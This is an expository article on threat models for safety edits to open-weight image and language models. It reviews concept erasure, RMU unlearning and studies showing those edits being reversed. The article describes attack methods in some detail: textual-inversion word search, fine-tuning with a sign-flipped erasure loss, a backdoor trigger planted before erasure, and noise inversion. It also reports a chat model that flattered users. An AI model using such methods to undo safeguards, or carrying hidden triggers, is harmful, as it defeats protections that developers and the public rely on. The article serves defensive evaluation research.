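# Attackers who hold the weights: threat models for safety edits to generative models, and fine-tuning as the baseline attack

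## Removing a concept or a capability from a released model

Generative AI models learn from very large collections of text and images, including things their developers would rather they had not learned, such as an illustrator's style, a celebrity's likeness, explicit imagery, or technical knowledge that might help someone build a weapon. A safety edit is a change to a trained model's weights meant to remove one such thing and leave the rest of the model alone. Researchers call this concept erasure for image generators and usually call it unlearning for language models, where the aim is a model that acts as if it had never trained on certain data. The target is whatever the edit is meant to remove, which may be an object, a style, a body of knowledge or a behaviour.

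Removing a concept or capability is harder when the model has open weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) uses that term for models whose trained weights anyone may download and run, and keeps "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Anyone who can download a model can also modify it, so a developer who publishes an edited model gives it to the people the edit was meant to stop. Their obvious attack is to fine-tune the model on examples of what the developer removed.

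### Weights, losses and updates

A neural network is a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets them. The developer picks a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model's output is on a given example. For a language model the loss is low when the model gave high probability to the word that actually came next. Calculus then gives the gradient, which records for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose a little. A gradient update nudges all the weights at once in the direction that lowers the loss:

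$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \lambda \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\lambda$ for the size of the step. Training is this line, repeated a great many times on different examples.

Fine-tuning applies the same training procedure to an already trained model, using a comparatively small dataset. Developers fine-tune a model to make it polite, good at law, or, as in the example below, unable to draw a French horn. An attacker who wants to restore that ability runs the same kind of update with a different loss.

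Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. The standard way to avoid this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For example, if a layer multiplies its input by a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix $W$, which has about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA replaces $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096. It trains only $B$ and $A$, which together have 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as $W$. After training, one can add $BA$ into $W$ to get an ordinary model again. Using LoRA therefore counts here as changing the model's weights, even if the original file is unchanged.

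### Erasing an object from an image generator

Most concept erasure research uses Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that turns text prompts into images. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes the model's three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers. Guided by those numbers, a denoising network turns random noise into a compressed form of the image. An autoencoder, which can both compress and expand images, then expands the result to full size.

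To train that network, developers add a known amount of random noise to a compressed image and have the network predict the noise from the noisy image and its caption. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise in it, removes some, and repeats until a clean compressed image remains. The autoencoder then expands that image. In practice, the software runs the network twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions, which is roughly what the prompt contributes to the picture.

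Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, turned this difference around. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy. Take a partly noisy image, and let $n_c$ be the noise that the frozen copy predicts in it when given the name of the target, and $n_0$ the noise it predicts with no prompt at all. Given the same image and the target's name, the second copy learns to predict

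$$n_0 - \eta\,(n_c - n_0)$$

The term in brackets is what the words "French horn" add to the frozen model's prediction. The edited model learns to output the prediction with no prompt minus $\eta$ times that contribution, where $\eta$ sets the strength of the edit. It therefore steers away from French horns when a prompt asks for one. The procedure needs no photographs because the model generates its own training images from the name. Training takes 1,000 gradient updates, each on a single image.

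The scope of the erasure depends on which weights are trained. The prompt enters the denoising network through the cross-attention layers, so training only those layers ties the erasure to the target's name. Gandikota and colleagues do this for artists' styles. For objects and nudity they train the other layers, which gives a broader erasure that does not depend on the prompt's wording but does more damage to neighbouring concepts.

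The evaluation used ten edited models, each with one easily recognised object erased, and 500 generated images per object. A standard image classifier found the requested object in 78.2% of the original model's images and 12.6% of the edited models' images. For objects that had not been erased, accuracy also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%.

Results for individual objects differ widely from the averages. Erasing the French horn cut accuracy on it from 99.6% to 0.4%, but also lowered accuracy on the other nine objects from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing churches had much less effect. The classifier still found one in 54.2% of images, against 73.8% before, because the edit tended to remove the crosses and leave the building. Stronger settings of $\eta$ erase more of the target but do more damage to other output. Styles were easier to erase than objects. In a small study, 13 people rated on a five-point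 scale how likely it was that an image came from a given artist, and the average for imitations fell from 3.21 to 1.12 after the edit.

The object test used the prompt "an image of a" followed by the name of the class. This is a fair model of an ordinary user, but someone determined to generate a particular object, such as a French horn, could try other methods.

### Scrambling what a language model knows

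A language model's knowledge of a subject is not tied to a single name that can be subtracted, so unlearning methods usually work from two sets of example text: the forget data, whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain data, whose influence should stay. The best-known method of this kind is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it alongside a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

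RMU leaves the model's final answers out of its loss and goes after its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes from a text and passes to the next. In the notation of *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an account of the method on the Alignment Forum, let $a_\ell$ be the original model's activations at some layer $\ell$ and $a'_\ell$ those of the edited model. On forget data, training minimises

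$$\|a'_\ell - c \cdot u\|_2^2$$

where $u$ is a random direction, drawn once before training starts, and $c$ is a large fixed number. On retain data it minimises

$$\|a'_\ell - a_\ell\|_2^2$$

and a weighting factor sets the balance between the two. The first term pushes every passage about the target towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers have nothing useful to work with. The second holds everything else where it was.

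Li and colleagues first published the method as CUT, which used a less arbitrary direction. They took the model's activations on "You are a novice at" some topic and subtracted its activations on "You are an expert at" the same topic. CUT lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the benchmark's biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. The model's score on a broad exam of academic subjects fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The three other methods they tried on the same model either removed much less or ruined the model. But CUT also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security along with the hazardous material.

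The edit is also small. Li and colleagues found it was enough to compute the loss at one layer and update only that layer and the two before it.

### Why developers edit weights at all

There are two older ways to keep a model from producing something, and both have serious problems once the weights are public.

One approach is to add a filter, a separate program that checks prompts or outputs and blocks the bad ones. The first Stable Diffusion release came with a filter for explicit images. Since the code was also public, users could remove the filter, and Gandikota and colleagues cite an August 2022 tutorial for doing so, billed in its title as taking five seconds. Filters work reasonably well when a company runs the model on its own servers, but people who run it on their own computers can choose not to use them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight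 AI Model Risk Management*, call filters trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model.

The other approach is to clean the training data and train from scratch. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours by Gandikota and colleagues' estimate, but the model still produced images with exposed body parts. On 4,703 test prompts, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 such images, the retrained 2.0 model produced 417, and an edited copy of 1.4 produced 134. The inventors of the editing method ran this comparison themselves, so the results call for some caution, but the edit took only 1,000 updates, far less compute than retraining.

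Data filtering has improved since. Casper and colleagues describe a pipeline for language models that took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model, though it discarded many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work well for keeping out knowledge of whole scientific fields, but poorly for preventing simpler tendencies such as toxicity. It also has to happen before training, so if a problem appears later or the filter missed something, the developer has to filter the data again and retrain the model from scratch.

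Editing the weights looked like a solution because it takes little compute, works on a finished model, and leaves no separate component for a user to delete. On their project page, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their method "is not easy to circumvent because it modifies weights". They made a stronger claim in the paper's abstract, that nobody could circumvent the erasure even with access to the weights, and concluded that the method makes the model safe to distribute.

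Fine-tuning might still reverse the erasure, even though there is no switch that turns the concept back on. If 1,000 gradient updates can make the model avoid French horns, further updates might undo the change, and the paper gives no argument that they could not. Later in 2023, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall et al., 2023) showed that concepts erased by seven methods, including Erased Stable Diffusion, could be recovered even without changing the weights.

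### Threat models

The early claim was true for users who could only delete the filter, but unsupported for anyone who could fine-tune the model. The claim lacked a threat model, which would have specified which of these users it covered.

A threat model is a description of the attacker a defence is supposed to stop, covering the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget. With an image generator, the goal could be to get one recognisable French horn, or to make the generator draw them as reliably as the original did. With a language model, it could be to make the model pass a quiz or give usable help. Access ranges from typing prompts into a website to holding the file of weights. An attacker who holds the file can use a frozen-weight attack, which allows reading the weights and computing gradients but not changing the weights, or a weight-changing attack, which modifies them, usually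 by fine-tuning. Knowledge includes whether the attacker knows which editing method the developer used. The attack budget is the data, computation, time and skill the attacker is assumed to have.

If a paper omits any of these, "robust" could mean almost anything. An afternoon of fine-tuning can undo an edit that survived a month of clever prompting, so prompting results alone don't show whether an edit resists fine-tuning. To their credit, Pham and colleagues list five assumptions about their attacker, including that the attacker cannot change the weights.

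Li and colleagues built their main test around an attacker who reaches the model through an API, a company's online interface, and sees only its output words and their scores. Their diagram of unlearning in use shows a provider of closed models applying it before serving customers. They also tested an attack somewhat beyond that attacker's reach, an automated search for character strings that make a model answer. The search succeeded in under 50 steps against the unedited 34-billion-parameter model, but still produced gibberish against the edited one after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one high-end GPU. This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because the test used only two prompts. The search also left the model's weights unchanged, so the result gives no reason for confidence about a copy that someone has downloaded and can train.

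For a released model, the relevant property is tamper resistance, the degree to which a safety edit survives deliberate changes to the weights. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defender can at most make this difficult. If so, a claim of tamper resistance needs to specify how much fine-tuning, and on how much data, the edit can withstand.

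### How capable the downloadable models are

This matters largely because the models people can download are not far behind the ones they cannot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each of the best open-weight models on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

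Such figures depend on the date and the measure used. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grew by a day every day after that. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about four months in September, both on the research group Epoch AI's general index and on a measure of how long a task a model can finish. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in cybersecurity, one of the subjects that Li and colleagues tried to remove. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the gap to the best existing models is larger than any of these figures.

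Three to seven months is still not long, and an open release is permanent. In April 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o was found to flatter its users and encourage self-harm, the company went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that, according to Casper and colleagues, people download more than 3 million times a month. A developer who later finds a flaw in a safety edit can publish a better one, but anyone who has the old weights can keep using them.

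## Five assumptions about the attacker

Pham and colleagues tested whether seven erasure methods had really removed their targets, and specified their attacker's resources and limits in advance. The attacker has the edited model's weights and components, knows which erasure method the developer used, can find example images of the target, and has "moderately significant computational power". The attacker may not modify the weights.

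Recent papers on defences still test against much the same attacker, so we should ask what each assumption gives the attacker and whether real attackers resemble this one.

### The weights and components

First, nobody monitors an attacker who holds the weights. They can run the model on their own machine as often as they like, with no filter and no account to lose. They can also give it inputs that a website would refuse. A visitor to a hosted image generator can only type words, but someone with the weights can add a made-up word to the model's vocabulary, with an embedding (the numbers that represent a word in the model) that matches no existing word. Concept Inversion, the attack that Pham and colleagues used, searches for such an embedding.

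The search depends on gradients. The calculation of how the loss would change with each weight can also be used to find how it would change with each number in the input. An attacker who has the weights can therefore compute which small change to the input would make the output more like a French horn, while an attacker without them has to try a prompt, look at the picture and guess again.

An attacker without the weights is weaker but can still do harm. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) compared several attacks on models edited to stop producing nudity. One attack, which prepares its prompts on a stand-in model without using the edited one, succeeded against Erased Stable Diffusion 87.3% of the time. Two attacks that used the edited model's gradients succeeded 75.0% and 76.1% of the time. The 87.3% result suggests that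 keeping the weights private would not have protected this edit. The attacks start from different prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that gradients are useless.

Kim and Qi sort attacks by whether they require access to the image model's internals. They call such access rare in the real world, but essential for stress tests. Rarity seems right for a model that a company keeps on its own servers, but not for Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download.

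### The erasure method

The assumption that the attacker knows how the model was edited, even though the developer could keep the method secret, comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a treatise on military ciphers. One of his rules was that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy, and that it should do no harm if the enemy gets hold of it. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle, and take it to mean that the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. Only the key is kept secret because it is short and easy to replace, whereas replacing a leaked design means rebuilding everything that uses it.

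*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the principle to machine learning. It allows a defender to keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker who can query the system cannot extract it. Random numbers drawn each time the model runs meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

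By this standard, the recipe behind a safety edit is a poor secret, because the developer can't replace it in a file that people have already downloaded. The file may also reveal part of the recipe, even the list of erased concepts. The attack in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) uses the edited weights of a model whose original is public to try to identify which concepts the developer erased, and how many. It generates no images, does no fine-tuning and needs no knowledge of the erasure algorithm.

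Mansi and colleagues also mention more ordinary leaks: deliberate open-sourcing, reverse engineering, online breaches and insiders. For the seven methods, Pham and colleagues didn't need a leak, because they used edited models that the inventors had released, or else ran public code.

Knowing the method matters because it lets an attacker adapt. Researchers learned this from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often only slightly, to make a model err. Inventors of defences would report success after an existing attack failed, and then somebody would adjust the attack and break the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried to test against adaptive attackers. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. The problem persists with language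 models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve recent defences against malicious prompts, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

Something similar happened on a small scale with concept erasure. Pham and colleagues began with textual inversion, a standard technique for teaching a model a new word from a few pictures, and it was enough to defeat five of the seven methods they tested. It failed against Negative Prompt, which leaves the weights alone and changes how the software makes the picture. The software normally runs the network once with the user's prompt and once with no prompt, then exaggerates the difference between the two runs. Negative Prompt uses the target concept's name as the prompt for the second run, which pushes the picture away from that concept. The attack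 worked once Pham and colleagues included this step in its loss. Safe Latent Diffusion, a more elaborate method of the same kind, also needed its own attack. An evaluator who didn't know how these two methods worked could easily have reported that they were robust.

These two cases also show how artificial the set-up is. Both methods leave the original weights in place and act only while the software generates an image. Someone running the model at home could get past them by running the same weights with ordinary software, without needing a new word.

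### Example images and computing power

The attack needed only 6 pictures for an artist's style, 30 for an object and 25 for a person. Pham and colleagues assume that the attacker finds these with an image search. For nudity, they generated examples with the original Stable Diffusion and kept the 382 images in which a detector found exposed body parts.

An attacker with no pictures at all can go further down that road. Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*, restore an erased concept by fine-tuning the edited model, using only the target's name and a copy of the unedited original. The original generates the training images. It also supplies the training signal. With $n_c$ and $n_0$ again standing for the original's predictions with and without the target's name, the edited model learns to output

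$$n_0 + \eta\,(n_c - n_0)$$

This is the formula that Gandikota and colleagues used to erase concepts, with the minus sign changed to a plus. At $\eta = 1$ the edited model learns to copy the original model's prediction, and larger values push it further towards the target. The attacker doesn't need to know which erasure method the developer used.

However, anyone who has the unedited original can already make the forbidden pictures with it. The attack is still a useful test of whether an edit can be reversed, but it matters less as a threat unless the attacker wants something else that only the edited model offers. If a developer releases only the edited version, the attacker needs outside examples again. These are easy to get for an art style or a musical instrument. They could be hard to get for a hazardous technical subject, since they may be the very material that the developer wants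 to keep out of reach.

The "moderately significant" computing power was one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Most attacks took 1,000 updates, and those on celebrities' faces took 5,000. Memory limited one attack, the one on Safe Latent Diffusion, which corrects each step of image generation in a way that depends on all the earlier steps. Storing all the steps would have taken too much memory, so the researchers approximated the correction from a sample of them. They found that more memory gave a better approximation and a stronger attack.

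Security researchers generally dislike counting the effort an attack takes as protection. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues would not count a defence as secure if a cluster of ordinary GPUs could overcome it in a day. If Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard, every safety edit to a released model fails this standard, and edits can be compared only by how much work they add for the attacker.

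### No changes to the weights

The last assumption is that the attacker cannot modify the weights. Pham and colleagues assume this because fine-tuning the edited model on enough example images would be a "trivial approach" to un-erasing the concept.

Ruling out fine-tuning because it works too well makes sense when the question is whether the concept is still in the model. If a model draws French horns after being trained on hundreds of photographs of them, it may have learned them from the photographs. That explanation is harder to believe when every weight has stayed the same and the only addition is one made-up word. The restriction also makes a successful attack more impressive, because the attacker had fewer options.

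None of this carries over to an unsuccessful attack. Carlini and colleagues make this point about attackers who may change an image only slightly. A system that fails against such a limited attacker will almost certainly fail against a realistic one, but a system that holds up may still fail when the attacker is realistic. Likewise, a safety edit that withstands frozen-weight attacks may still fail against fine-tuning.

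Defence papers have this problem too. *BARRIER* (2026), which introduces a new erasure method, tests it for nudity with three attacks, including the one from Pham and colleagues. That attack succeeded 13.7% of the time against the new method and 86.3% of the time against Erased Stable Diffusion. This is a large improvement against an attacker who searches for inputs, but none of the three attacks changes a weight. Mansi and colleagues are more explicit. Their stronger attacker has the edited weights and knows the unlearning procedure, but "does not modify the model parameters". They run separate tests of recovery by changing the model, which makes clear what each result covers.

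The habit probably comes from research on classifiers, where it made sense. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker with no limits could flip bits in a network's weights, and they exclude such attacks because no defence against adversarial examples could withstand them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) likewise treats attackers without limits as better suited to sanity checks than to realistic threat models. A spammer, for example, can send any email to a company's mail server but cannot edit its spam filter, so a threat model that forbids editing is realistic there.

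An attacker who downloads a model has the file on their own disk and can change it. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) starts from the fact that, after release, the provider no longer controls whether users train the model further. The rule against modifying weights therefore restricts only the study, not the real attacker. According to *Obfuscated Gradients*, threat models should not contain unrealistic constraints, and this rule is unrealistic for an open-weight model.

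The term "white-box" can hide the gap between what an attacker is able to do and what a threat model allows. Nasr and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who has the architecture and all the parameters, can observe the model's internal states, and can compute gradients with respect to the inputs or the parameters. Such an attacker can already compute a gradient update and only has to save the result to fine-tune the model. The attacker whom Pham and colleagues describe also has the example images and the GPU, and so could fine-tune the model if the threat model allowed it.

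Tae and colleagues give an idea of how much an attacker gains by being allowed to change the weights. They too ran everything on a single A100. Averaged over six erasure methods, edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced explicit nudity on 8.6% of test prompts before the fine-tuning attack and 40.3% after it. For FLUX, a newer image generator with a different architecture, the figure rose from 7.6% to 50.5%. The attacks in their comparison that did not change the weights were much less effective on Stable Diffusion.

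It is hard to say how much worse. One of those attacks, UnlearnDiffAtk, uses gradients to search for prompts. Its success rate against Erased Stable Diffusion was 3.5% in the tests by Tae and colleagues, 43.2% in *BARRIER* and 76.1% in the paper by Mansi and colleagues. The detectors, prompts and model versions were not all the same, but a spread this wide is a reason not to trust any single comparison between kinds of attack.

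### Which attackers have which access

The table sets out five kinds of access and the situations they fit.

| Access | What the attacker can do | Where this happens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Type prompts and look at the results | A hosted model whose owner keeps the weights private |
| Gradients with frozen weights | Read every weight and use gradients to search for inputs, but change nothing in the model | Mostly research; also a service that runs a public model and accepts users' own word vectors |
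| A fine-tuning service | Choose the training examples, while the company runs the training and keeps the weights | A hosted model that customers can adapt to their own data |
| Free modification of weights | Train on any data with any loss for any number of updates, or replace whole parts of the model | An open release, or weights that have leaked |
| Tampering before the edit | Plant something in the training data or the original model, then wait for someone else to do the editing | The supply chain: data from the web and models from public repositories |

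An attack that leaves the weights frozen has one plausible use outside research. Suppose a website runs an edited model that is also available for download, and lets its users upload words they have made themselves. An attacker could find a working word on a private copy and then use it on the website, where they can't change the weights. This case is narrow, because most people with a private copy would have no reason to go back to the website.

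The fine-tuning service is the only case in the table where the attacker can change the weights but can't read them. The company can inspect the training data, limit the number of updates, and test the result before letting anyone use it. It can't do any of this once the same model can be downloaded.

Leaked weights belong in the same category as an open release, even though the developer never intended one. A company may reasonably plan for attackers who can only type prompts, but a single breach or disloyal employee can give an attacker weights to fine-tune. Fewer people may have the weights than after an open release, and the developer can still fix the hosted version, but it can't fix the leaked copy.

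### Tampering before the edit

All the attackers so far start with a model that someone has already edited. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Not Forgotten*, study an attacker who acts before the edit. Their Erasure Evasion Backdoor ties a harmless-looking trigger, such as a meaningless string of letters, to a concept the attacker expects someone to erase later. The attacker might publish an altered model on a public repository, where a well-meaning third party downloads it and removes the concept, or might only publish poisoned pictures and captions for others to collect as training data. The attack succeeds if the trigger still brings the concept back after the edit.

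Across six erasure methods, the most persistent version of the attack brought back erased objects, such as birds and ships, 71.6% of the time on average and 94.4% at best, where chance would give about 10%. A developer might not notice, as the results for celebrities show. After one of the methods, Unified Concept Editing, asking for the celebrity by name produced a recognisable face only 2.1% of the time, which looks like a successful erasure, but the trigger produced one 82.5% of the time.

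Receler held up best of the erasure methods. Under attack, erased celebrities still appeared 19.0% of the time and erased objects 34.9%, but Receler damaged the model's ability to draw other celebrities even without an attack. Poisoned data alone brought back erased celebrities 80.2% of the time against one method and 0.3% against another. Braun and colleagues tested data poisoning by fine-tuning an existing model, so it is less clear how well the trigger would survive in a model trained from scratch on a much larger dataset.

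Comparing the weights with those of a clean copy of the model reveals obvious traces of some versions of the backdoor, although the most persistent version is harder to spot. A monitor on the network's internal activity could also separate prompts containing the trigger from clean ones fairly well. That helps a company that runs the model itself, but someone who downloads the model can leave the monitor out. Anyone who knows the trigger only has to type it into a prompt, and needs no GPU, example images or access to the weights.

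## Recovering a concept while the weights stay fixed

A planted trigger only helps an attacker who reached the model before the edit. An attacker who arrives later and cannot change the weights has to find an input that still makes the model produce the target concept. Concept Inversion uses textual inversion to learn a made-up word that does this.

### Learning a word from pictures

Stable Diffusion's text encoder starts by splitting a prompt into words or pieces of words and looking up a vector for each one, which in version 1.4 is a list of 768 numbers. Textual inversion adds one entry to the lookup table and freezes everything else. To recover a French horn, the attacker would:

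1. add a placeholder word to the vocabulary and give it a starting vector;
2. take an example photograph of a French horn, compress it and add a known amount of random noise;
3. have the network predict that noise, given a prompt such as "A photo of" followed by the placeholder;
4. make a gradient update to the new vector's 768 numbers, with the squared error as the loss;
5. repeat steps 2 to 4 with other photographs and other noise.

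In symbols, the attacker looks for

$$v_* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c(v), t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

where $v$ is the placeholder's vector and $v_*$ is the value that gives the lowest average error. The example photograph is $x$, the added noise is $\epsilon$, and $t$ sets how much noise there is. The noisy compressed photograph is $z_t$, and $c(v)$ is the encoded prompt containing the placeholder. The network's prediction is $\epsilon_\theta$, with $\theta$ standing for the edited weights. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over photographs, noise and noise levels.

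This is the same loss that trained the model. Fine-tuning would lower it by changing $\theta$, but here $\theta$ stays fixed, so the vector can only steer the network towards something it can already draw. The attacker can then put the placeholder in an ordinary prompt and generate as many new images of French horns as they like, each from fresh random noise.

### Seven erasure methods

Pham and colleagues tried this on every Stable Diffusion erasure method they knew of as of September 2023, using version 1.4 of the model. Averaged over seven methods and ten objects, a classifier found the erased object in 9.89% of images when the prompt named it and in 57.94% when the prompt used the learned word. The figure for the unedited model was 77.9%. In tests on two film stars, the share of images with a recognisable face rose from 8.15% to 67.13% with the learned word.

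For artists' styles, 50 people looked at five real works by an artist and rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that another image shared the style. The attack raised the average rating from 1.31 to 3.7, above that for the unedited model's imitations. For nudity, the attacked models also produced more exposed body parts than the unedited model did. This is probably because the attacker fits the learned word to clear examples of the target, while the meaning of an ordinary word depends on whatever captions were in the training data.

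The results vary a lot around the averages. The table gives the percentage of images in which the classifier found the object, before and after the attack.

| Method | French horn | Chain saw | Church | Average of ten objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 99.3 | 68.6 | 79.6 | 77.9 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 0.0 → 81.6 | 0.0 → 64.0 | 0.8 → 87.4 | 0.2 → 60.1 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.4 → 99.4 | 0.0 → 43.6 | 10.0 → 82.2 | 2.9 → 59.4 |
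| Ablating Concepts | 0.0 → 66.6 | 0.0 → 17.8 | 0.4 → 72.6 | 0.04 → 45.5 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.0 → 59.0 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.9 → 44.6 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.2 → 87.0 | 0.0 → 2.0 | 56.2 → 65.6 | 10.6 → 40.3 |
| Negative Prompt | 62.4 → 99.0 | 4.0 → 82.8 | 25.4 → 78.4 | 28.6 → 76.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 17.0 → 97.6 | 0.8 → 86.6 | 20.6 → 72.0 | 23.0 → 79.5 |

The last two methods in the table leave the original weights in place. For the five that edit them, the attack raises the average from 3.5% to 50.0%. This is somewhat lower than the headline number, but it is still a bad result for methods that were supposed to remove the object, since the object appears in half of all images.

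The attack also failed in some cases. It recovered no churches or English springer spaniels from Forget-Me-Not, and almost no chain saws from Forget-Me-Not or Selective Amnesia. Pham and colleagues point out that models that resisted the attack could also produce poor images for unrelated prompts, and argue that such models are of little use. Forget-Me-Not's inventors had published no training details for objects, so Pham and colleagues chose the settings themselves, increasing the training until the erasure looked effective. Some of these failures may therefore come from a stronger edit than the inventors would have used.

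### Erasure as an input filter

Pham and colleagues think the erasure methods work like a filter on inputs and leave the concept in the model. The methods' developers tested their edited models on the target's name and closely related prompts. A model can pass such a test if the edit breaks the connection between the name and the image, even if the model can still generate the image from other inputs.

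Their evidence is that the learned words also work in the original model. They took a vector learned on a model with Van Gogh's style erased, put it into unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, and got paintings in his style. If the vector had worked by exploiting an oddity created by the edit, we would not expect it to have the same effect in the original model. The learned words could also be combined with other words to put the target in new scenes, about as well as in the original model. The transfer result consists of sample images for one style, so it supports the filter reading but doesn't show how general it is.

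Later measurements suggest that the reading fits some methods much better than others. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes avoidance, where the edit steers the model away from a concept it can still draw, from destruction, where the edit makes the concept itself unlikely. The team, which included inventors of both Erased Stable Diffusion and Concept Inversion, ran textual inversion on ten objects and three styles. It recovered the target in 71.2% of images from Unified Concept Editing, 65.9% from the version of Erased Stable Diffusion that trains only the cross-attention layers, and 31.8% from the version that trains the other layers.

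Textual inversion recovered the target only 0.6% of the time after gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at predicting noise on images of the target. But the edited model drew unrelated concepts correctly only 52.2% of the time, compared with 75.0% for Unified Concept Editing. Lu and colleagues found that, across the methods they tested, the edits that best resisted the attack tended to do the most damage to other concepts.

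### Could the word create the concept?

People invented textual inversion to show a model things it had never seen, such as a particular dog. A serious objection, then, is that the learned word might have created the French horn rather than found it. If textual inversion can teach a frozen model anything, we learn nothing about the edit by recovering an erased concept, because even a model whose developer had carefully filtered the concept out of the training data would fail the test.

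In one of two controls, Pham and colleagues applied textual inversion to four film characters in unedited Stable Diffusion. To check which images the model could have been trained on, they searched the LAION-5B collection and found many images of Sonic and Miles Morales, few or none of Gwen Stacy, and none of Spider-Man 2099, whose film came out after the collection did. The learned words worked significantly worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099.

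The other control was cleaner because the researchers chose the training data. They trained two small image generators from scratch on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one on all ten digits and one with every zero left out. Textual inversion worked worse in the model trained without zeros. This is a small-scale retrained control. The same comparison would be useful for Stable Diffusion, but training that model from scratch is far more expensive.

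Both controls give the expected result, but they are small. The results are sample pictures without success rates, and "worse" could still include partial success. A model trained on only nine digits also has little to build a zero from. Stable Diffusion was trained on images of cathedrals, chapels and steeples, so a vector might combine these into a passable church even if the edit had removed churches. The objection is therefore weaker for a specific face, which is hard to build from other faces, than for a broad category that resembles many others.

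### Training the defence against the attack

Once Concept Inversion was public, developers could use it while making the edit. STEREO, a method from 2024, does roughly this. It searches for a word vector that brings the erased concept back, trains the model to erase the concept under that vector too, then searches again. Among other defences, Kim and Qi list AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder against adversarial inputs, and RACE, which does the same for the denoising network.

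STEREO searches for vectors that bring the concept back while it erases the concept, and this helps a lot against attackers who run the same kind of search. In tests by Lu and colleagues, textual inversion recovered the target concept in 6.3% of images from a model edited with STEREO. The edit again did a lot of damage to unrelated concepts, on which accuracy fell to 52.8%.

AdvUnlearn shows how narrow such protection can be. In *TINA*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked it with UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for prompts made of real word pieces, and recovered nudity 23.2% of the time. Textual inversion, which can use any vector, succeeded 76.8% of the time against the same defence. Testing with only the prompt search would have made AdvUnlearn look fairly strong.

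Some erasure failures appear only under attacks that don't search for words. Lu and colleagues let the original model carry out the first few of 50 denoising steps and had the edited model finish the picture. The model edited with STEREO produced the target 3.2% of the time after five steps by the original and 21.2% after ten. Because the half-finished picture obviously contributes to the result, this is weaker evidence that the concept survived the edit than recovery with a learned word. Lu and colleagues also added extra noise during generation, with no search for an input, and picked the best of several attempts. In some cases this recovered a church after both textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had failed.

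### Leaving out the text

If the defences work mainly by breaking connections between text and pictures, an attack might do better without any text. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) argues this, and tests erasure methods with prompts, learned words and recovered starting noise.

The last of these relies on deterministic image generation. With a suitable sampling procedure, the same model, prompt and starting noise always produce the same picture. An attacker can therefore take a picture of the target, run the procedure backwards to find the noise that would produce it, and check whether the edited model generates the picture from that noise. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) tested this on models edited by several methods and closely reconstructed the supposedly forgotten images, using starting noise that looked reasonably typical of random samples.

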